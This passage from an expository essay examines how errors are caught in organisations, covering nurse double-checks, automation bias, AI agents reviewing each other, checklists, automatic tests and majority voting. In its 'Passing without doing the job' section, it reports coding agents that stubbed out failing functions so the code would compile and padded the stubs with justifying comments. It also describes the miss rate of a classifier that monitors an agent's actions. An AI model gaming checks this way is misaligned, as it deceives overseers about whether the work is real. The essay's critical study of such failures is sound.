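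Where the rules required a double-check, doses that received one were not significantly less likely to be wrong. The odds of an error were 11% lower, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average. Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses when the rules did not require it, and the odds of an error for those doses were 29% lower. Nurses who choose to ask for a check may be more interested in a genuine second opinion. Careful nurses may also ask more often and would have made fewer errors anyway, a possibility that observation alone cannot rule out.

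The observers saw too few independent checks, 36, to test whether independence works. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence for double over single checking, partly because most comparisons did not establish how independent the checks were. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, lists practical reasons why nurses take short cuts: frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. In the simulated ward of *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff typically caught or avoided six of eight planted hazards but performed only one of the seven steps of a proper double-check.

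Human review gives mixed support to the argument's third premise, that scaffolding explains most of the gap between people's errors and organisations' failures. Some reviews catch many errors, while others are a formality and catch few. Priming also matters in the design of AI systems, because an agent that submits a spreadsheet with a paragraph explaining why the figures are right primes its reviewer, much as the first nurse did by reading out the dose.

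### When people check AI

People who review a machine's work are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept its output without checking it enough. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled studies of software that advises clinicians. When the software was wrong, its users were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than clinicians working without it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The inexperienced readers therefore corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions and changed about a fifth of the right ones to wrong answers. If most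 of a system's suggestions are right, adding such a reader makes a hospital's results worse. The experimenters wrote the suggestions themselves, and readers who had worked with a real system for months might know better when to distrust it.

Routine approval is harder to prove than automation bias, because a good reviewer of a good agent also approves most of its work. The competent reviewer in the worked example approves 88.5% of reports, and she would approve 94% if the agent erred only 1% of the time. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Anthropic wrote of approval fatigue, but the approval rate alone doesn't establish that fatigue was the cause. To distinguish a competent reviewer from someone who clicks "yes" without reading, an employer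 would have to plant errors, as Schroter and colleagues did.

Professionals who do not know that a machine produced the work can be quite strict. METR, whose time horizons appeared in the previous section, examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects that uses automatic tests to grade each fix, or "patch", an agent writes. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what code enters three of these projects, reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing which patches came from a machine. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests. Some of these were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem.

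The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. Taken at face value, that is a 32% false rejection rate among experts reviewing their own software. The true rate is probably lower, because the maintainers worked without their usual automatic tests and standards may have changed since. They also rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four fifths of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were over minor problems.

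METR corrected for this strictness by dividing the approval rate for AI patches by 68%. If maintainers approve 34% of a model's patches, METR counts 50% as acceptable. This is right if maintainers reject every bad patch (*d* is 100%). If they catch 80% of bad patches, a 34% approval rate means only 29% of the patches were acceptable. The estimate of "roughly half" may therefore overstate how well the agents did.

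The comparison also put the agents at a disadvantage by giving them one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after the first review. The newest of the five models dates from September 2025, so current agents may do better. But the study shows how much a company can miss when it treats code as finished because it passes the tests.

Research has no equivalent of a software test, so reviewers have to judge whether an argument holds. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days and $3,000 for use of the model, plus computing time for experiments. Researchers who had spent months on the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.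 The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. Another run on one of the questions, with a different model and harness, had similar faults.

The agents debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers without help. But one grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Catching that mistake requires knowing what else the agent could have tried. A reviewer who checked only whether each experiment ran and each number matched the logs would have passed the paper.

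Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them and had their own preferred answers to the same questions. They were probably still better placed to judge the papers than ordinary referees. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS, the conference the original papers were written for, has twice had two separate committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If AI can write papers at almost no cost, a developer can submit dozens there and announce the one that is accepted. The graders in this experiment needed days for each review, and few organisations could find such people to check everything an agent produces.

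### When AI checks people

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training. Penda's AI Consult tool sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's model GPT-4o while the patient is still in the room. A green mark means no concern, a yellow bell signals advice the clinician can ignore, and a red alert interrupts her until she acknowledges it. She makes the final decision in every case.

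*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool across 39,849 patient visits. Independent doctors graded a sample of the notes without knowing which group they came from. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff helped write the paper.

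These percentages describe a modest change in a high error rate. The study also gives the number of visits needed to prevent one error, about 18 for diagnosis and 14 for treatment. Together with the percentages, these numbers imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 50%. The tool missed many mistakes. The doctors still found a treatment error in 34% of visits where its last verdict on the treatment was green. They found one in 68% of visits where the verdict was red, so they considered the treatment acceptable in about a third of those visits.

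The grading was unreliable. When two doctors assessed the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the tool's apparent misses and false alarms must therefore be the doctors' mistakes.

The clinicians' response mattered as much as the model. In the first month, many of them left red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then appointed colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool and showed clinicians how their record compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed near 40% in the group that could not see the alerts.

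A randomised trial of the same tool followed within days. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range was 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

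Experts examined 1,000 of the red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or entirely appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 72%. Here the clinicians trusted the tool too little, which is the reverse of automation bias. An alert helps only if someone acts on it, so if a tool flags 70% of errors and its users fully correct a fifth of those, the tool and its users together fully correct 14% of errors.

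Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, and the experts rated their diagnoses and treatment plans as more appropriate. But they did not clearly differ from other clinicians in their use of antibiotics and malaria drugs. This may be because a clinician can clear an alert by adding a missing detail to the record without changing the patient's treatment. The trial may also have been too small to detect a difference. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting a modest benefit in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

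Treatment also seldom fails in primary care whatever the clinician does, because many infections clear up by themselves. In the first study, doctors found treatment errors in about half of all visits, while in the second, treatment failed for about one patient in fifty. The share of uncaught errors that affect the result (*h* in the earlier notation) is very small here, so a check can prevent thousands of errors without a visible effect on patients. The check may still matter a great deal to a few of them. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a child who, a specialist later confirmed, had a condition that may require surgery.

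### When AI checks AI

A company that wants to avoid paying human reviewers will have one model check another. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' work was reviewed by a separate agent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, even after up to fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. But it listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agent that received the list treated them all alike, usually by adding a caveat and narrowing the claim.

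This reviewer had a perfect record, but Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that a program that rejected everything would have done equally well, because both papers deserved rejection. Their experiment therefore doesn't measure how often a reviewer rejects good work, and neither do Waites's figures.

The experiment also illustrates a limit of review. If an agent cannot answer a question correctly, any answer that gets past the reviewer is always wrong, however good the reviewer is. Sending work back helps only if the next attempt is better. The agents also had access to other AI reviewers, and one of them, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports, behaving somewhat as if one approval were enough, although nobody had told them it was.

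AI reviewers can match human ones at grading documents against written criteria. Korom and colleagues had two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, grade the Kenyan notes under the doctors' instructions. On whether the clinician had erred in taking the patient's history, each model agreed with the doctors slightly more than the doctors agreed with one another. By the models' grades, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 19% to 22%, compared with 13% by the doctors' grades. The models may have found a larger effect because they graded more consistently, as random grading mistakes make any real difference look smaller. Or they may have favoured notes that another OpenAI model had helped to shape, which would be a serious flaw in a reviewer. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

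Anthropic has published both rates used in the formula. Its coding agent can consult a classifier instead of users, who approved 93% of requests. The classifier is a model that decides whether each action stays within what the user asked for. In Anthropic's own tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The false rejection rate is very low, but with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

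Suppose that one action in 1,000 oversteps. Over 100,000 actions, the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 bad ones and let 17 through. It would also stop about 400 harmless ones, so more than four fifths of its interventions would be mistaken. The classifier is still worthwhile if the agent can easily try another route. Whether the 17 misses are tolerable depends on what they do. An 83% detection rate is good enough if they only create unwanted files, but not if one of them deletes a customer database.

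## Checklists, procedures and automatic tests

A reviewer has to spend time on every piece of work. Checklists, procedures and automatic tests take less effort to repeat, because someone decides once what good work requires and everyone can reuse that decision.

A checklist is a short list of items that workers confirm at a set point in a job. A procedure lists the steps of the job in order. An automatic test is a program that runs a piece of work, usually software, and compares the outcome with a result someone specified in advance.

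### How they work

A checklist replaces memory, and small lapses add up when every step matters. If a doctor remembers each of five steps 95% of the time, and her lapses are independent, she completes all five in only 77% of cases. If a checklist raises that to 99% per step, she completes all five in 95% of cases.

A checklist can also force a pause. A surgical team that must stop before the first incision has a chance to notice that it has the wrong patient's notes. A written record lets colleagues see which step is missing, because its box is empty.

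The strictest arrangements block the next step until a condition is met. Many cash machines return the card before they release the money, so customers can't take the cash and leave the card behind. Software firms often set up their systems to reject any code change that fails a test.

In the formula *p* × (1 − *d*) × *h*, a procedure mostly lowers *p*, the share of tasks on which the worker errs, while a test raises *d*, the share of errors caught. Like a reviewer, a test has a detection rate and a false rejection rate, but fatigue doesn't affect it, and running it a thousand times takes few resources. However, running it again on the same work rarely catches anything new, and it covers only what its author thought to specify.

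### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through before anaesthesia, before the first incision and at the end of the operation. *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* notes the unusual claim that the checklist works everywhere, in rich and poor countries alike.

Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals. They followed about 3,700 patients before the hospitals introduced it and about 3,950 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. *Surgical checklists* reports these as relative reductions of 47% and 36%, and describes evaluations of the checklist as overwhelmingly positive.

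A much larger study in Canada was less encouraging. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both changes could be due to chance. The uncertainty range for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher, which is consistent with a modest benefit in Ontario but not with anything close to a halving of deaths.

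Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so the checklist's effect can't be separated from that of other changes at the time. Before the checklist, the death rate in Ontario was already half that in the eight hospitals, which left less room for improvement. Staff in the eight hospitals also knew that researchers were recording what they did, and this alone may have made them more careful.

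Another explanation is that Ontario's teams did not really use the checklist. Lucian Leape, who led the Boston study of drug errors, argued this in an editorial on the results. The hospitals had reported near-perfect use, but the province required them to publish those figures, and a team can tick every box without pausing to do the checks.

Studies elsewhere make Leape's explanation plausible. *Compliance with Surgical Safety Checklist completion in the operating room* (Melekie and Getahun, 2015) found that teams at an Ethiopian hospital used the checklist in 39.7% of 282 operations. According to *Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list*, the most common barrier is resistance from individual team members, especially senior doctors.

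Comparing death rates between operations in which teams completed the checklist and those in which they skipped it would make the checklist look better than it is. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* cites work by van Klei and colleagues, who found poor compliance in urgent cases and with sicker patients. These patients are more likely to die whether or not the team completes the checklist.

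### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

A central venous catheter is a tube that doctors insert into a large vein to give drugs and monitor the patient. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) describes an intervention in 103 intensive care units in Michigan. The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months.

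The Michigan checklist covered five practices: washing hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, using full sterile barriers, preferring the vein under the collarbone, and removing catheters that patients no longer need. Except in emergencies, staff could stop a doctor who skipped a step. The units also got a dedicated equipment cart, regular meetings, reports of their own infection rates and a programme to change attitudes to safety, so the checklist was only one part of the intervention.

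England tried to repeat this success from 2009 to 2011 with a programme called Matching Michigan. In adult units, the rate fell from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days to 1.48, almost exactly Michigan's final figure. The units joined in four successive groups, so researchers could also track the units still waiting to join, and these were improving just as fast. Each new group started at about the rate the previous group had reached. Infections that patients caught before they arrived in intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell in parallel.

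For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of which were in the Matching Michigan programme. Staff in one of the 17 said the programme had transformed their care. Staff in five said it had reinforced what they already did, and those in the other 11 attributed little of their practice to it. Staff in only eight of the 17 understood that they should use the checklist while inserting the catheter, and staff in only two consistently did so. Hand-washing and skin cleaning were still good nearly everywhere, because the Department of Health had been promoting the same practices since 2007.

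The English results therefore don't cast much doubt on the five practices. They suggest that staff can come to follow good practices in many ways, including through a formal checklist. Michigan's units started with twice as many infections and their staff had not seen the list before, so it had more to add there. Dixon-Woods and colleagues also cite a randomised trial outside Michigan in which hospitals using the original programme improved faster than the background trend.

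The people in charge locally made a large difference. In the transformed unit, the lead consultant had a senior nurse watch each insertion and encouraged her to interrupt, even when he was doing the insertion himself. In another hospital, a junior doctor described inserting catheters with just a pair of gloves because the consultant in charge did it that way. Some executives pressed units only for their monthly figures, and one senior nurse said that this had turned the work back into ticking boxes.

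Some of the fall in infections may not have been real. Units counted their own infections, and a unit that tests less will find fewer. In a sample of 17 units, the number of blood cultures ranged from about 5 to 40 per 100 patient days. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a later surveillance report, also mentions substantial variability in detection, diagnosis and reporting.

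These studies give some support to the third premise, that scaffolding explains most of the gap between people's errors and organisations' failures, but less than the Michigan figures alone suggest. A before-and-after comparison does not separate the effect of the newest piece of scaffolding from the effects of other improvements made in the same period. This problem is worse for AI agents, because the models themselves improve every few months.

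### Procedures in a shop run by an agent

In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let an AI agent nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, did everything alone and lost money. It sold tungsten cubes at a heavy loss when employees talked it into discounts. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

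The company ranks making Claudius follow procedures among the most effective changes. In the first phase, the agent answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. In the second, its instructions made it check both with research tools before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the promises became more realistic.

Other changes relied less on the agent's good behaviour. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost, and a new tool let Claudius collect a customer's money before ordering the goods. Claudius still could not pay suppliers, so no purchase could go through without a person's approval, even if a customer had persuaded Claudius to make it.

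Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests for lenient treatment of customers. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But Cash approved about eight lenient requests for each one it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the revenue entirely. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite Cash's management. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. A third agent, which designed and sold custom clothing, was more successful, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division of roles.

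It is unclear how much the procedures contributed, because other things changed too. Claudius moved to newer models, Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and received better tools and instructions. Its customers, Anthropic's employees, had also begun to tire of haggling. A fair test would run the same model in the same shop with and without the procedure, much as Marsden and colleagues did in their simulated settlement.

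### The port of Bun

The strongest case for automatic tests as scaffolding comes from software. Bun is a widely used toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs. Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and employs its creator, Jarred Sumner. In May 2026, he had agents translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, as he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026).

He made the change because Zig leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and Bun kept crashing or leaking memory when someone got this wrong. A style guide could have told programmers what to do, but reviewers would have had to enforce it. Rust's compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, catches many of these mistakes and rejects the code. The port therefore replaced a rule that people had to remember with an automatic check. About 4% of the new code is in sections marked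 "unsafe", where the compiler's guarantees are weaker.

The scale was unusual:

| Feature of the port | Figure |
|---|---|
| Original code, without comments | 535,496 lines in 1,448 files |
| Time from start to merging the new code | 11 days |
| Automated workflows | About 50 |
| Agents at work at the peak | About 64 |
| Model use at public prices | About $165,000 |
| Sumner's estimate for doing it by hand | Three engineers for about a year |

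Each workflow was a procedure in which one agent wrote or corrected code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their suggestions. The workflows ran in a fixed order. Agents first wrote a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust and tried it on three files. They then translated everything else, worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, got Bun's basic commands to run, and finally turned to the tests.

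Bun's old and new versions were written in different languages, but its existing tests were written in a third, TypeScript, so they could run on both. On one platform, there were about 60,000 tests and nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on six platforms, with none deleted or skipped.

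Each failed test gave an agent a specific fault to repair and a way to check the repair, without anyone having to read a million new lines. But Bun's developers had built up the tests over years, and the $165,000 does not include the cost of that work. A firm without a similar collection would have to write one before it could copy the method.

Sumner was also busy throughout. He spent about three hours working out the translation rules with the model, read over the guide, and watched the workflows for most of the 11 days. When agents made a mistake repeatedly, he usually changed the workflow and left the code to them. Within minutes of starting on the full set of files, for example, several agents were running commands that disrupted one another's unfinished work, so he had the workflow forbid those commands. Later, when heavy tests threatened to exhaust the machine, he decided that instructions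 were not enough and had the operating system limit each agent's memory and processing power. (The machine still crashed several times.)

By July, Sumner had fixed all 19 known regressions, which are things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. This figure counts only known faults in released or nearly released work, so it isn't comparable to Panko's error rates for code before inspection. More faults may have surfaced after Bun made the Rust version its standard release in August.

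The new version was in real use by July, as Anthropic had been shipping it inside its coding agent, Claude Code, since June. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the new version number in his own copy. Most of the other evidence comes from Sumner, whose employer sells the model that did the work.

The sharpest criticism comes from Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks how tests that missed the bugs in the old code could be enough to justify accepting a million new lines that nobody had reviewed. Kelley overstates the lack of review, because two agents checked each line and Sumner read a good deal of the code himself, but no person read it all.

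Sumner's figures support part of the objection. The new version fixes 128 bugs that are present in the last Zig release, all of which reached users despite the tests. However, a port has an easier standard to meet than a new program, because it only has to behave as the old one did. Tests that missed the old bugs could still be good at detecting new differences, but they could not detect a difference in behaviour that no test exercised. One agent had replaced a much larger number in the original with a temporary value of 64, leaving a note to change it later. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some users' projects exceeded the new limit.

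Good work can also fail a test. One of Bun's tests passed only if reading data nested 25,000 levels deep caused an error. The Rust version of Bun needed less memory and read the data successfully, so it failed the test.

### Passing without doing the job

The Bun agents also show how work can meet a requirement without serving its purpose. When Sumner asked for all the parts of the program to compile, agents replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty ones, which compiled. Some agents also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within hours, but Sumner had been watching the agents. The full test suite, which was still to be run, would probably have exposed the empty functions.

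Project Vend may be another example. Discounts at the shop fell by 80%, but if the aim was to stop it giving money away, refunds have to be counted too. Anthropic doesn't give the sums involved, so the net effect is unknown. The nurse who complained of box-ticking was describing the same problem in people.

Agents make the problem worse in one respect, because they can easily keep trying until they pass. Suppose that on a certain kind of task, an agent writes a correct program in 30% of attempts and a wrong program that passes the tests in 10%. If it keeps trying until a program passes, a quarter of the programs it delivers will be wrong. Suppose that on a harder kind of task, only 2% of attempts are correct and 10% are still wrong but pass. After 20 independent attempts at each task, the agent will have a passing program for 92% of these tasks, but five out of six of those programs will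 be wrong. This happens even though the tests catch a larger share of the wrong programs on the harder tasks, about 90% compared with 86% on the easier ones. A high pass rate after many attempts is therefore weak evidence of correctness on hard tasks, and a firm should want to know how many attempts each success took.

Even well-run projects can have weak tests, as METR's study of agents' patches showed.

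Much office work has no test, or has one that comes too late. The old version of Bun supplied a right answer for nearly everything the new version had to do, but a forecast of next year's sales has no right answer to compare it with when it is made. A law firm can check automatically that every case cited in a memo exists, and an accountant can check that the columns add up, but a memo or a set of accounts can pass these checks and still give bad advice. A shop can partly judge a decision by its profits, but those arrive weeks later and depend on many other decisions.

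Where nobody can test the result, a firm can still require steps that usually lead to a good one, as Anthropic did when it made Claudius look up prices. Such a procedure covers only the mistakes that someone foresaw. An employee asked the shop to agree in advance on a price for January's onions. Claudius and Seymour Cash had researched suppliers, worked out the terms and were ready to go ahead when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Anthropic could add a legal check to the procedure, but it would then have to decide which requests need one and who or what is competent to do it.

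## Redundancy and shared errors

The second agent in Anthropic's shop, Seymour Cash, gave no protection against the illegal onion contract because it made the same mistake as the first, Claudius. Redundancy means giving a job more parts or workers than it needs, so that the system still works if one of them fails. It can make a system far more reliable than any of its parts, but only if the parts rarely fail together. A common-cause error is one that several workers or agents make together because of a shared source.

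### Reliable wholes from unreliable parts

The classic proof that redundancy works concerns early computers, which contained thousands of vacuum tubes that could each misfire. In lectures that appeared in print in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them give. His basic component, the "majority organ", takes three inputs and passes on the value that at least two of them carry. If each input is wrong with probability *η*, independently of the others, and the organ itself malfunctions with probability *ε*, its output is wrong with probability

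*η*\* = *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³)

If a vote-counter takes the majority of three independent inputs, each wrong 10% of the time, its output is wrong 2.8% of the time when it works perfectly and 3.7% of the time when it malfunctions in 1% of cases. However good the inputs are, the output's error rate can't fall below the vote-counter's own malfunction rate. If the vote-counter malfunctions in a sixth of cases or more, repeated voting drives the error rate towards 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. A firm that asks a language model to choose among several agents' reports has an unreliable vote-counter of this kind.

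The formula also requires independent errors. Without independence, the output is only guaranteed to be wrong no more than *ε* + 3*η* of the time, which is a worse bound than for a single input. Von Neumann therefore shuffled the wires between stages to keep errors from coinciding. He warned that without this shuffling, a machine might in effect retain errors and perpetuate them.

Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 tubes would need about 14,000 copies of every line to run for eight hours between errors if each basic component failed in 0.5% of its operations. He considered this impractical with the technology of his day. But by his estimate, 25% more copies would make the machine about 1,600 times as reliable.

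The political scientist Martin Landau applied the idea of redundancy to government in 1969, when reformers wanted to remove duplication from public agencies. His paper opens with a flight on which something went wrong with the rudder and the pilot landed safely using other features of the aircraft. He argued that agencies need the same kind of overlap. One of his reasons, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), was that an organisation with the absolute minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives rocket launches as an example. The US Defense Department was paying an average of over $400 million per launch, and learned that a launch could cost under $100 million only when SpaceX built a rival rocket.

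Landau also claimed that adding parts one at a time multiplies reliability. This is true of independent spares. If each fails 10% of the time and any one of them can do the job, two fail together 1% of the time and three 0.1%. But a pilot can tell that the rudder has failed, whereas a manager with two conflicting sales forecasts may not know which is wrong. She can tell from two forecasts that there is a problem, but she needs a third to outvote the mistaken one.

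Two redundant programs can be enough if the system has a safe way to stop. Knight and Leveson describe two such systems in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings. If the programs disagreed for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

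An office could do the same by giving each task to two agents and sending disagreements to a person. If each agent independently gets 10% of tasks wrong, both are right on 81%, exactly one is wrong on 18% and both are wrong on 1%. Even if they always give the same answer when both are wrong, only 1.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong, and the person settles 18% of the tasks.

### The arithmetic of voting

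The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet had studied votes as a way to find the truth in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that decides between two answers by majority. If each voter is right more than half the time and errs independently of the others, larger groups are right more often, and a huge group is almost always right. With an odd number *n* of voters who each err with probability *p*,

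P(majority wrong) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters err. Suppose that each of three voters errs 10% of the time. Exactly two of them err in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of cases, and all three in 0.1%, so the majority errs 2.8% of the time. With five voters, it errs 0.86% of the time. Voting makes matters worse if the voters are usually wrong. Three voters who each err 60% of the time produce a wrong majority 65% of the time.

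Now suppose that a common cause makes all the voters err together in a share *c* of cases, and that each voter still errs with probability *p* overall. In the remaining cases, each voter errs independently with probability *e* = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), and the majority errs with probability

*c* + (1 − *c*) × P(majority wrong at error rate *e*)

If *p* is 10% and *c* is 3%, *e* is about 7.2%. The table compares this group with fully independent voters:

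| Voters | Majority wrong if all errors are independent | Majority wrong if all err together in 3% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 3.1% |

Going from three voters to seven more than doubles the cost. It removes nine tenths of the remaining errors if the agents err independently, but less than a third if they share some errors, and in that case no number of voters gets the error rate below 3%. An employer who measures only how often each agent errs will find 10% either way, and so can't tell whether the agents share errors.

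Agents' errors can coincide even if the agents err independently on any given task, because some tasks mislead nearly everyone. Suppose that agents err on 6.3% of ordinary tasks and on 80% of misleading ones, and that misleading tasks make up 5% of the work. Each agent's overall error rate is then 10%, and a majority vote of three agents is wrong 5.6% of the time. On the misleading tasks, however, the majority is wrong 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a single agent. With very many agents, the majority is right on all the ordinary tasks and wrong on all the misleading ones.

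Philosophers have long doubted that the theorem applies to real groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls both of Condorcet's conclusions controversial, that larger groups do better and that huge ones are almost infallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the assumption of independence "notoriously violated" and prove a weaker theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the assumptions of independence and competence are hard to justify together. It is easier to believe that voters err independently once the task is fixed, but then it is harder to believe that they are usually right on every task, because some tasks are misleading.

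### Programs written separately

Software engineers tried to make errors independent by having several teams write the same program. In "N-version programming", *N* versions run side by side and a voter accepts the majority's output. The case for it depends on the assumption that programmers who work separately make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson doubted this, because people who solve a hard problem separately often make mistakes in the same places.

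To test it, the experimenters had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another, and the experimenters accepted each program only after it had passed its own set of 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

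Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two of the cases, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared faults came from misunderstandings of mathematics. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, which isn't true when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that any of the three could be the middle point. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the shared faults. A shared teacher was not the obvious explanation either, because in their preliminary analysis every common fault had affected programs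 from both universities. The most experienced programmer of real-time systems, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also shared several faults with the others.

The effect of voting can be calculated from the published counts. If an engineer picks three of the 27 programs at random, at least two of them fail together in about 37 cases per million, compared with about 700 failures per million for a single program. If failures were independent, at least two would fail together in only about one case per million. Voting would therefore have cut failures by a factor of about 19, rather than the more than 600 expected with independent failures. That reduction is still valuable, and it may understate the benefit, because two programs can fail on the same case in different ways, and a voter would then detect the disagreement.

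Knight and Leveson concluded that the technique might still work, but that it may be less reliable than theory predicts and that engineers should not yet rely on it where lives are at stake. Proponents attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger systems.

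In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that a system's versions fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high. If a system must fail less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for longer than that to see whether its versions fail together too often.

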